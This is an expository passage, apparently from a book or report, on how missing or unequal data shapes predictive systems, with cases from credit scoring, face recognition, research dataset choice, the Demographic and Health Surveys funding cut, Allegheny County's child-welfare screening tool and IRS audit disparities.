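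Such ratios matter most in searches of large databases. If the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison, a search through a million strangers produces one false match on average. The same search produces ten for a group whose rate is ten times as high. Raising the threshold for everyone reduces false matches but makes the algorithm miss more true ones.

The gap differed greatly between developers, and some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups. NIST has kept the test open to new algorithms and publishes each one's false match rates by age, sex and region of birth, so buyers can compare them. In the 2019 results, several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern, probably because their developers had trained them on many more East Asian faces.

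## Too little recorded about each person: credit scoring

Nearly every American adult has a credit record, but some of those records contain very little.

Lenders in the United States regularly send three national credit bureaus the details of each customer's accounts: the debt, the credit limit, and whether payments arrived on time. Scoring companies, chiefly FICO and VantageScore, train models on old records to predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt, typically within two years. The inputs, as Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) explain in *Credit Access in the United States*, include repayment history, balances, how much of the available credit a person is using, and the age of the accounts. They can't include race, income, location or the person's age. The company then converts the prediction into points:

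score = a + b · log(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where p is the predicted chance of no default. On this scale, a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds by the same amount. If 40 points double the odds and a score of 700 means odds of 20 to 1 against default, then 740 means 40 to 1.

Almost everything in a credit file comes from borrowing. Someone who has paid rent and phone bills on time for twenty years, but never had a loan or a credit card, may have no file. Immigrants start with a blank file, even if they repaid loans in their home country. When a file has few entries, one late payment from years ago can also lower the score disproportionately, according to Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality*.

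### How many people have no record

In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in December 2010. A technical correction in June 2025 cut that estimate to 13.5 million, because the original data had left out files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts (CFPB, 2025). The latest estimate, for December 2020, is 7.0 million.

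| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record with no recent activity, no score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Record with too little history, no score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The correction to the 2010 estimates hardly changed the number of people without a credit score. It mostly reclassified people from having no credit record to having a record without a score, so much of the apparent gap in coverage was a lack of information about people who already had records. In 2020, about 32 million adults still had no score.

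The count of people without a record is also sensitive to small errors, because the CFPB gets it by subtracting the number of credit records from the number of adults. A 1% error in the number of records would change the 2020 figure by about 2.5 million. The CFPB has not yet broken down the new figures by group. Bakker and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people and found only a modest difference by class. Of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth, 90% had a credit record, compared with 94% of those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

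### Biased scores and noisy scores

A score is biased against a group if it is too low on average for the group's members. It is noisy if the errors cancel out across the group but are large for individuals. Suppose a lender approves anyone with 660 or more, and 100 applicants deserve a 680. If bias lowers each score by 30 points, they all get 650 and the lender refuses them all. Adding 30 points to every score in the group would fix that.

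Now suppose that half the scores are 50 points too high and half are 50 points too low. The average is still 680, but 50 creditworthy people get 630 and are refused credit. Adding points can't fix this, because a 630 may belong to someone who deserves a 680 or to someone who deserves a 580.

A lender that knows a score is unreliable will rely more on the average for similar applicants:

estimate = w · score + (1 − w) · average, with w = V ÷ (V + N).

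V is the variance of true creditworthiness among these applicants, and N is the variance of the scores' errors. Suppose an applicant scores 700 in a group whose average is 640. If the scores are reliable and w is 0.9, the lender's estimate is 694. If w is 0.3, the estimate is 658, and the lender refuses the applicant even though 700 is well above the cutoff. In a group whose average is above the cutoff, the same calculation helps applicants with low scores, so noise mainly lowers approvals in groups whose average is below it.

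Noise also makes bias hard to diagnose. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black and 47% of White borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within four years. By that test, the score overrates Black borrowers. But among people who did not fall that far behind in the following four years, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than White people's, which looks like bias in the other direction. No imperfect score can pass both tests while repayment rates differ between groups. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) use simulations to show that noise alone can make a score fail the first test if the groups' true risks differ.

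### Fifty million credit records

Blattner and Nelson measured this noise in the records of 50 million anonymous consumers at TransUnion, one of the three bureaus. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and counted people in the bottom quarter of the bureau's income estimates as low-income. To get round the selective labels problem, they used a proxy label based on whether the applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years.

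This proxy is rough. Among approved borrowers, only 42% of those who fell behind on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage, and only 35% of those who fell behind on the mortgage also fell behind on other debts. Its advantage is that it covers nearly all the refused applicants.

VantageScore 3.0 ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 86.3% of the time among non-minority mortgage applicants and 80.5% of the time among minority applicants. The figure was 78.7% for low-income applicants and 86.8% for everyone else.

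Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on data from 364,979 applicants to see whether the scoring method was at fault. Their best model combines many decision trees and uses 219 facts from each credit report. The table shows its accuracy on a separate test sample, using the same measure as before.

| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
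| One new model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

The new model ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranked everyone else, so a better algorithm is worth having. But most of the accuracy gap between the groups remained, and separate models and reweighting made almost no difference. The training sample had over 80,000 minority applicants, which was enough to learn from. The same facts predicted default in much the same way in both groups, so a separate model had little more to learn.

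The contents of the files mattered more. VantageScore's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Accuracy was also lower for people with a serious past default or no mortgage on file. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by these characteristics. Differences between groups in the mix of file types accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones.

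Thin files don't explain all of that. Thin files with no past default were about equally common among minority and non-minority applicants (14.3% and 15.1%), but thin files with a serious default were more than twice as common among minority applicants (23.8% and 10.9%). A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that past default alone could account for most of the explained part of the minority gap.

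The unexplained half was concentrated among people with clean files, where the model has to predict a first default. Adding data on payday loans, which rarely appear in ordinary credit records, didn't narrow the gap. In a revision dated June 2021, Blattner and Nelson suggest that the rest may be impossible to eliminate, because minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes and a lost job is hard to predict from any record. They leave open whether bank-account data would help.

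People with identical records get identical predictions, so a better algorithm can't make up for missing information. For example, 100 applicants might have files that all show one credit card, two years old and paid on time. If ninety of them have a 2% chance of default and ten have a 42% chance, the best possible model gives every one of them 6%, which is right on average. A lender with a limit of 5% would then turn away the ninety low-risk applicants along with the ten high-risk ones. The model could separate them only if it had more information about each person, such as how steady their income is.

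### What equal precision would change

To estimate the harm caused by noise, Blattner and Nelson modeled a mortgage lender that sees two signals about each applicant. One is a credit score, and the other stands for everything else the lender knows, such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Each signal is the applicant's true creditworthiness plus a random error.

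To work out how much lenders know about applicants, researchers need the default rate of borrowers who only just got approved. If these borderline borrowers are much riskier than average ones, the lender must be good at telling applicants apart. US regulators periodically examine banks' lending in poorer areas, and banks tend to lend more freely just before an examination. Judging by these extra loans, borderline minority and non-minority borrowers defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% and 6.3%. From these and other figures, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the typical error in a minority applicant's score was 2.2 times as large as in a non-minority applicant's.

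They then reduced the errors to the same size for both groups and let the simulated lender decide again. Minority approvals rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, which cut the gap with other applicants from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. The rate of mistaken refusals fell from 9.7% to 6.0%. This result is the source of the widely repeated claim that better data could halve the disparity in approvals. The claim doesn't hold for low-income applicants, whose gap shrank only from 17.8 to 17.0 points. Mistaken refusals rose in that group from 6.2% to 8.6%, while mistaken approvals fell from 9.9% to 5.5%.

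The result depends on the strong assumptions that true risk and the errors in the signals follow bell curves, that competition leaves lenders with no profit, and that lenders respond to risk only by approving or refusing loans, never by changing the interest rate. It also assumes that nobody's behaviour or underlying risk changes. The simulated lender knows each group's average risk and how reliable each group's scores are, although American law forbids lenders to use minority status. The evidence on borderline borrowers comes from refinanced mortgages in lower-income areas, and it is weakest for low-income applicants.

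The June revision keeps the estimates but adds a reason to doubt that better data could produce the full improvement. If part of the gap in accuracy is irreducible, no data set will make the scores equally precise across groups, and the estimated halving of the approval gap is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

In the opposite simulation, where the lender sees only the credit score, mistaken refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% among minority applicants and doubled to 12.6% among low-income applicants. Information from outside the credit file already protects some good applicants from mistaken refusal, which is a reason to look for more of it.

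### Rent, bank accounts and phones

Rent payments are the obvious data to add to credit files. VantageScore points out that unpaid rent often reaches these files through collection agencies, while rent paid on time mostly goes unrecorded. Many tenants therefore can't build credit by paying rent on time, though missing a payment can hurt them.

The Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in which tenants chose whether to take part and landlords reported only on-time payments. A control group waited four months for reporting to start. According to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must Have Amenity for Credit Conscious Renters* (2025), reporting made tenants much more likely to have a VantageScore and to reach at least 601, the start of the "near-prime" range. The housing group NLIHC notes that the renters most likely to gain are those with low or no scores, who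 are more often under 25, Black or Hispanic, or living in low-income neighbourhoods.

Scores rise partly automatically, though, when only on-time rent payments can be added to the file. Whether rent data helps predict default is more important. VantageScore says that adding on-time rent payments helped its newer model, VantageScore 4.0, identify 11% more defaults, but the company has a commercial interest in that result.

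Few credit files include rent data so far. A 2025 TransUnion survey cited by the Kansas City Fed found that 13% of renters have their payments reported to the credit bureaus. FICO's *Has the Reporting of Rental Data to the Credit Reporting Agencies Increased?* found a rental account on file for 3.5% of adults in rented housing. Only 0.07% of people with a usable FICO score would not have had one without rent data. FICO competes with VantageScore, so it has an interest too, but its count comes from actual credit files and is probably the better guide to what lenders see.

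Recent rules favour wider use of rent records in credit scoring. *Rent payment reporting on the rise as tenants eye mortgage advantages* (The Real Deal, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the federal housing regulator ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to accept VantageScore 4.0, which can take rent into account. These two companies buy a large share of American mortgages, so lenders pay close attention to what they accept. A new California law requires landlords to offer tenants the option of having on-time rent reported, according to *Tenant self-reporting grows as GSEs add rent-based score* (National Mortgage News). HUD, the US housing department, notes that an earlier state law for subsidised housing let landlords charge tenants up to $10 a month for this reporting.

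Bank accounts show more, including how steady a person's income is and how close the balance gets to zero. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) tested models on credit accounts that lenders opened in 2018 and 2019. Machine learning models that used both credit records and bank data gave the most accurate predictions for every subgroup and the highest approval rates for most. Adding bank data helped less than switching to machine learning did. People with little or no credit history had the most to gain but were the hardest to study, because a test on opened accounts can include only people who got credit. An applicant who is refused also loses a chance to build a longer credit file.

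There is less evidence on phone and app use, which some lenders treat as a sign of reliability. Open Banking Expo describes a lending model based on customers' behaviour on a digital platform, including how often they ordered and at what time of day. The model predicted better for people with a longer history on the platform, so newcomers were again harder to assess because little was recorded about them.

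All these sources carry risks for applicants as well as benefits. Bank statements can reveal medical bills, gambling or donations to a church. If careful tenants volunteer their rent records, lenders may start treating a missing record as a warning sign. Full reporting would also lower the scores of people who pay late. According to the revised abstract of Bakker and colleagues, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of White Americans have a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report by age 30. In the same abstract, measured income and wealth account for at most 10% to 35% of such gaps between groups. Bakker and colleagues also cite research on mortgage borrowers in which more account information would widen the gap between Black and White scores. Fuller files could therefore help many Black applicants who are likely to repay, yet lower the average score of Black applicants.

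## How available data influences which systems are built

Thin files make credit scores less accurate, but the scores still exist. Unequal data can also affect whether anyone builds a system for a group's problem, because it changes which projects look worth starting.

### The builder's decision

Before building a predictive system, a company, university or agency has to guess what the training data will cost, how accurate the system will be, and how much somebody will pay for it. The payment may be sales revenue or part of a hospital's or ministry's budget. Suppose the builder gets the data first, finds out whether it can predict the outcome, and develops a product only if it can. The expected profit is

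p · (R − D) − C,

where C is the cost of the data, p is the chance that the predictions are good enough, R is the revenue if they are, and D is the cost of turning the model into a product.

Suppose two systems for clinics would do equal good, and each would bring in $1.5 million and cost $0.3 million to develop. One predicts which patients will miss an appointment, which clinics already log. The other predicts which housebound patients are in untreated pain. Nobody records that, so the builder would also have to pay nurses to visit people and ask.

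| | Missed appointments | Untreated pain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of data (C) | $0.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Chance that it works (p) | 80% | 50% |
| Expected profit | 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.1 = $0.86 million | 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.9 = −$0.30 million |

The missed-appointments project is more likely to work because the builder can look through the logs before committing, and other teams have probably published results on similar logs. But the cost of data matters more here. If the pain data cost only $0.1 million, that project would be worth $0.5 million even with a 50% chance of working.

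Suppose two companies in different countries could both use the pain data, which costs $0.9 million. If the data were free, each company's project would be worth $0.6 million, so neither would pay for the data alone, even though the two projects together would be worth $1.2 million. This is the usual argument for collecting data with public money.

### Why sensible people search under the streetlight

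The streetlight effect is the tendency to pursue projects on which data already exists, even when better ones are unexplored. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. The man in the joke is a fool, but Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, show that rational people can do the same thing. (They revised the paper in June 2025.)

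In their model, several people take turns choosing among projects of unknown value. They see one another's choices but not the results. Then everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth and chooses again. Any number of people can pick the same project, and each receives its full value. The paper's numerical example has five people and five projects. Each project has a 20% chance of being worth 15, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 70% chance of being worth nothing.

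With no data at the start, everyone tries a different project and earns 3.6 on average. There is about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of the five projects is worth 15. In the second round everyone moves to the best project found, so the expected total is 14.6 each.

Suppose instead that everyone knows from the start that a particular project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12. Someone who explores first earns 3.6 on average, then has a 20% chance of moving to a project worth 15 and otherwise returns to the one worth 6. That averages 3.6 + 7.8 = 11.4, slightly less than 12, so nobody explores and nobody finds a project worth 15. Everyone earns 12 instead of 14.6. One explorer would have lost 0.6 on average, but the other four people would have gained a combined 7.2 on average.

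This problem arises only when the known project has middling value. If it is worth 15, everyone should take it, and if it is worth nothing, people explore the others. Excellent projects must also be fairly rare. If they are common, individuals benefit from exploring, and if they are almost non-existent, the whole group does better with the known project. Competition also weakens the effect, because people spread out when latecomers to a project earn nothing.

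### Gems and genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 participants in an online experiment. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, in rising order of value. In some rounds, the screen showed what one mountain contained. Showing a ruby cut the group's earnings by about 5% compared with showing nothing. In rounds with at least one diamond, it cut the chance that anybody found one by 56 percentage points (the paper's text gives this as 56%, but its table gives points). Earnings fell much less than discoveries because two guaranteed rubies pay almost as well as exploring. The fall in diamond discoveries shrank to about 24 points when only three players could profit from the same mountain, and disappeared when only one could.

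Scientists looking for the genetic cause of a disease similarly choose between genes that already have some evidence and the rest of the roughly 19,000 candidates. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between a gene called *APOA1* and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. But the gene responsible was *ABCA1*, which they did not identify until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak candidates. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

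To see whether this was typical, the study graded links between genes and diseases by the strength of the evidence in the DisGeNET database. The top tenth of links counted as breakthroughs and the next three-tenths as middling. Diseases whose best gene before 2000 was middling were less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak candidates.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the difference. Its introduction reports 16 percentage points and 3,864 diseases. Its tables describe 5,519 diseases and show a difference of 10.5 points among the 4,760 in the main comparison, with an average delay of 1.7 years. The tables show a difference of 16.5 points only for diseases that few scientists studied. For the most heavily studied diseases, the difference was about 4 points and not statistically significant. The tables are probably more reliable than the introduction,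 and their results fit the model's prediction about competition.

A disease with a middling early gene might have no better gene to find. To address this objection, Hoelzemann and colleagues use the fact that human genes also found in laboratory mice are cheaper to study and appeared in publications 2.6 years earlier on average. For some diseases, more of these genes happened to be middling, so scientists were more likely to have a middling lead by 2000. Using only this variation, the researchers estimate that a middling lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points.

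That figure isn't comparable with 10.5, because the comparison group now includes diseases that had their breakthrough before 2000. The method also has a weakness. If more of a disease's convenient genes are middling, fewer may be excellent, which would make breakthroughs rarer whatever scientists chose to study. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, and the timing gives the direction some support. After a middling discovery, the yearly number of new genes explored per publication fell by 24% of its average, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

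### From projects to social groups

The mountains and genes in the study are projects, and the study did not test whether the streetlight effect harms any social group. Its result applies to social groups only if projects with plenty of data mostly serve well-recorded groups, and poorly recorded groups would gain more from projects nobody has started. Unequal data alone isn't enough. If a system built on one group's records works just as well for the other, as some chest X-ray models nearly do, both groups benefit from projects chosen because data was available.

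For available data to influence which systems are built, projects that have data must also draw builders away from projects that lack it. A company with enough staff may work on both. The pull should be stronger in academic research than in business, because scientists get a good deal of credit for following up other people's findings, whereas the tenth company to sell the same product may earn very little. Competition can therefore push companies towards a neglected group, but only if they expect somebody to pay for the result.

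Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 142 papers on fairness in machine learning and the 36 data sets they used. None of the data sets recorded religion or political opinion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no paper used them to study fairness. Data-protection law makes some of this information hard to collect. However, more of the data sets recorded property or other signs of social class, and researchers seldom used those either. Missing data may explain why the field neglected religion, but it doesn't explain why researchers neglected poverty.

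### Which data sets researchers use

Machine learning researchers often reuse public data sets, which saves money and makes results comparable. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) counted how often papers used each data set listed on Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to data. For each research task, such as face recognition or translation, they measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all the data sets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the coefficient for the median task was 0.60. Adjusted for task size and age, it had risen by 0.11 since 2015. Data sets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all uses.

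Researchers often use data sets created for a different task. In more than half of computer-vision tasks, such data sets made up at least 71.9% of data set use. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their models on data made for that task. This reuse across tasks was much less common in language research, possibly because text is easier to collect and label.

Use is concentrated on a few data sets even though many are available. Koch and colleagues found that most research communities create more data sets than they borrow but use the borrowed ones more. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 5% of vision data sets were used in as many papers as the other 95%. Downloads from Hugging Face are similarly concentrated, according to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024).

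The same pattern appears in more specialised fields. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined 270 data sets for software that recommends products or films, and found that researchers used a few repeatedly and many only sporadically. In education research, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that winning a prize doesn't guarantee reuse. Papers in its sample used two prize-winning data sets six times each, but another only once. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) attributes the neglect of many driving data sets partly to poor visibility and to details scattered across papers and websites. Publishing data about a neglected group may therefore change little if builders can't find the data or haven't heard of it.

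Heavy use of a few data sets doesn't by itself show that data steers the choice of project, because researchers could share those data sets and still work on a wide range of problems. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) goes further and argues that the UCI archive, a popular free collection, led researchers to concentrate on the problems its data suited, sorting cases into categories and predicting numbers, at the expense of other work. This is an informed criticism of the field, but the paper doesn't measure the effect, and its claim is about kinds of problems rather than groups of people.

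### Computer vision and surveillance

Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures and video, could study anything a camera can see. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference to more than 23,000 patents that cite them, then read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. Of these 200 documents, 90% involved data about people, 68% involved human bodies or body parts, and only 1% dealt exclusively with something else. For the version that *Nature* published in 2025, Nature Asia reports that 90% of papers and 86% of patents involved data about people.

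Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent also rose, from 50% for papers from the 1990s to 79% for papers from the 2010s.

These figures depend on broad definitions. A patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list, so one that mentioned security cameras among many possible uses could count the same as one for a police system. The category of data about people included pictures of offices and roads. Every paper in the sample that the team read closely had been cited by a patent, so the sample is weak evidence about research that nobody tried to commercialise. Such studies may also miss some surveillance work because, as CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* points out, the research literature leaves out classified projects and unpublished industry research.

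Even if the figures are about right, they don't show that available data caused the focus on people. Photographs of people are plentiful, but so are customers who want to identify or track people, and Kalluri and colleagues trace the field's origins to military work. Some of those customers paid for the data. Of the eight most used face-recognition data sets in Koch and colleagues' study, four were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and these four accounted for about a third of all uses.

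### Missing datasets

Counting papers and patents can't reveal data sets that don't exist. The artist Mimi Onuoha made an installation about such gaps, a white filing cabinet full of labelled but empty folders. In *The Library of Missing Datasets*, Onuoha (2016) uses "missing" for data that does not exist but should, in areas where people otherwise collect a lot of data, so calling data missing involves a judgement about what somebody ought to have recorded.

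Miller's *Finding the blank spots in big data* describes one folder labeled "Trans people killed or injured in instances of hate crime" and another for mosques and Muslim communities that the FBI or CIA has watched. The agencies presumably have records of this surveillance, but the public can't access them. Anyone building a system with these data would need someone to collect the hate-crime data and someone to release the surveillance records.

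In a video for the research institute Data & Society, quoted in AIGA Eye on Design, Onuoha said that the gaps almost always involve the interests of the most vulnerable people. That may be true, but an artist's selection of folders can't establish it. Testing it would require a list of all the data that nobody collects, including data that would mainly interest the rich, and it is hard to see how anyone could compile one.

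### What happens when a survey stops

The United States was the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) for forty years. Interviewers typically visit 5,000 to 30,000 households in a country and ask about births, deaths, health, schooling and living conditions. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, the programme has carried out more than 400 surveys in over 90 low- and middle-income countries, many of which have incomplete registers of births and deaths. The programme cost about $47 million a year. When the US government withdrew its funding in February 2025, 23 countries had surveys in preparation or under way.

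The Demographic and Health Surveys were the only source for the United Nations' estimates of maternal mortality in 24 countries. They also supplied 57% of the data on deaths of children under five that the UN used for the least developed countries in its 2024 population estimates, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026).

Researchers also use the surveys to train models that estimate poverty from satellite images, with an index of what households own as the label. *Geospatial Foundation Models to Enable Progress on Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) uses survey data on more than two million households in 48 countries. According to the paper, an earlier set of tests used the same source for data on child mortality, women's education, women's body mass index, water, and sanitation.

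Developers can still use satellite images to produce a new poverty map every year after surveys stop. But without new survey data, they can't update the model when the link between, say, metal roofs and wealth changes, or check whether the map is right. The University of Edinburgh's *Using earth observation and machine learning for poverty mapping* explains that these models need survey or census data for both training and validation. AidData's *Can AI help beat poverty?* predicts that such tools can make up for missing surveys for a year or two and will then lose accuracy rapidly.

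*A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) maps wealth in Africa around 2025, using surveys of 42,993 places in 34 countries as labels, but some countries' surveys were already old. The latest Nigerian survey it used is from 2024, while the latest surveys from Chad (2014), Comoros (2012) and Angola (2011) are more than a decade old. The surveys also ask about subjects that satellites cannot observe, such as domestic violence, so satellite data cannot replace surveys on those subjects.

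Most of the existing programme has survived so far. The Gates Foundation provided a $39 million grant that ends in 2028, and by May 2026 the programme had released six new data sets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. The funding has not yet covered updates to the questionnaire, so builders who need data on a question that has never been in the surveys can't expect it soon.

### Whether data merely follows money

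The history of the surveys also fits a rival explanation, in which money and demand determine what people build, and people then collect the data for it. The survey programme began in 1984 as a way to track fertility, and the US government was willing to pay for it. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes explosive growth in data sets that test complex reasoning as researchers' interest shifted to it. Makers of face software found more photographs of dark-skinned women within months of an embarrassing audit. Simson and colleagues found that researchers who have data on poverty but no interest in the subject leave the data unused.

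Other evidence favours available data over demand as an explanation for what gets studied and built. Scientists studied genes shared with mice because it was convenient, and demand for cures can't easily explain that preference. Many people wanted image generation, yet researchers tested it on pictures collected for other tasks. Hoelzemann and colleagues also cite a study in which public satellite maps led to more discoveries of gold, which was already valuable, and drew new firms into the search.

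The two explanations are compatible, and the untreated-pain example shows where each would hold. A builder who expects more than $2.1 million in revenue will pay for the data if necessary, and one who expects less than $0.3 million won't build the system even if the data is free. Between the two figures, the builder goes ahead only if free data is available. Many projects for poor people probably fall in that range because they bring in modest revenue, whereas a face-recognition company with government customers can afford to collect the data it needs. For a group with no paying customers and no public budget, even free data may not lead anyone to build a system.

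To separate the effect of available data from the effect of demand, researchers need cases in which only one of them changes. Suppose an agency releases records on one group for an unrelated reason, such as a court order. If new products then appear for that group but not for similar ones, the data mattered. If a health ministry offers to buy a tool for which no data exists and builders soon collect the data themselves, demand was enough. Checking whether the data or the project came first is less reliable, because a company may commission data for a product it has already decided to build. The studies of data set concentration and computer vision describe patterns of use and include no such comparison.

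The cut to the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) comes close to a natural experiment. PRB reports that surveys in countries that never relied on US money for them continued without interruption, so researchers could compare how many new tools appear for those countries and for the countries that lost surveys. But *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, published by Devex, reports that the US government also cancelled nearly half of its multiyear foreign-assistance awards by value. A drop in new tools could therefore come from lower demand as well as lost data. A better comparison would use two kinds of tool in the same countries, those that need household surveys, such as poverty maps, and those that don't, such as flood forecasts. If the aid cuts reduced demand for both equally, any extra fall in the survey-based tools would be due to the missing data.

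## People served by a system and people scored by it

A predictive system can leave a group worse off even when the group has plenty of records and customers will pay for a system that uses them. The people served by a system are those it is supposed to benefit, and the people scored are those it makes predictions about. In the American hospital programme that ranked patients by expected spending, these were the same people, since a high score brought a nurse and extra appointments. A credit score makes predictions about borrowers mainly for the benefit of lenders, though a borrower with a good score gets a cheaper loan. The best result a person scored by a welfare-fraud model can usually hope for is that nothing happens.

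| | A high score brings help | A high score brings scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Much data on the group | Insured patients considered for extra care | Parents who use public clinics and benefits |
| Little data on the group | Poor people whom an aid programme can't find | Parents who pay for care privately, and owners of cash businesses |

More data usually helps the people a system serves. Among the people a system scores, those with few records may be left alone, but only if the system treats a missing record as a sign of low risk. If developers train a face recognition system on few faces from a group, however, it may produce more false matches for that group, and a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest. A group can therefore be harmed by having too few examples in the training data, even while its members are harmed by how much is in their own files.

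### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

When someone reports a neglected child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also shown the screener a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses records from the county's data warehouse, which held more than a billion when the political scientist Virginia Eubanks described the tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018). That was about 800 records per resident, but they were very unevenly spread. They cover earlier child-welfare cases, the county jail, juvenile probation, public benefits, and publicly funded treatment for addiction and mental illness. By Eubanks's count, a quarter of the variables in the first version directly measured the use of programmes for the poor.

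The county has far fewer records on families who pay privately for services. Suppose a simplified score adds two points for a parent's drug treatment and one for depression treatment. A mother who gets both at a public clinic scores three, while a mother with the same history and private insurance scores zero because the county gets no record of her treatment. County officials told Eubanks that they would love to have private insurance data, but she doubted that middle-class families would ever accept that.

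If the county investigated the same number of families, adding private records would shift some investigations from poor families to richer ones. It might also identify children in danger whom the present score misses. The tool is supposed to serve children but predicts largely from their parents' records, so a missing record can leave a child less protected because the parent avoids an unwelcome visit.

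The labels have problems too. The first version predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years and whether somebody would report the child again. Both are proxy labels that record what officials or callers did. Eubanks reports that people in the county called the hotline about Black and biracial families three and a half times as often as about white families, so any prejudice among callers affects the records before the software runs.

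Evaluations of the tool have been more favorable than this might suggest. An impact evaluation for the county by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford (2019) compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Screeners became somewhat better at identifying children who turned out to need further help, although part of the improvement faded with time. The gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case also narrowed. The evaluation found no sign that screeners had become more consistent with one another.

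*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimates that if the county had followed the scores alone, the gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 when screeners made the decisions. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because a tool can improve on earlier practice and still do worse on its own than people who can overrule it.

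The county replies that the tool never acts alone, and it called Cheng and colleagues' comparison hypothetical. It also points out that screeners could look up most of these records before 2016, but did so hurriedly and inconsistently. That is a good answer to the claim that the software created the surveillance of poor families, but it doesn't address the complaint about whose records the warehouse contains or help parents whose records are old. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised variables that record whether somebody has *ever* been in a county system, because good behaviour can't change them.

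### Tax audits and income that nobody else reports

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't record taxpayers' race. To find out whether it nevertheless audits Black taxpayers more often, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), used about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. From each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood they estimated p, the probability that the person is Black. With A equal to 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, there are two natural estimates of the gap in audit rates:

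weighted averages: Cov(A, p) ÷ (p̄(1 − p̄))

regression: Cov(A, p) ÷ Var(p)

Here p̄ is the average of p, and the covariance measures how much audits and p rise together. If race could be predicted perfectly from names and addresses, every p would be 0 or 1, the two denominators would be equal, and the estimates would agree. In practice, the first estimate mixes the groups and tends to be too low. The second tends to be too high if people with typically Black names and addresses are audited more regardless of their race. Under conditions that the researchers checked against data with known race, the true value lies between the two estimates. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

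Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers that is larger for those with children. Even among these claimants, the IRS audited Black people more often. It does most of these audits by letter, asking for proof that, for example, a child lived with the claimant. Someone who doesn't answer normally loses the credit.

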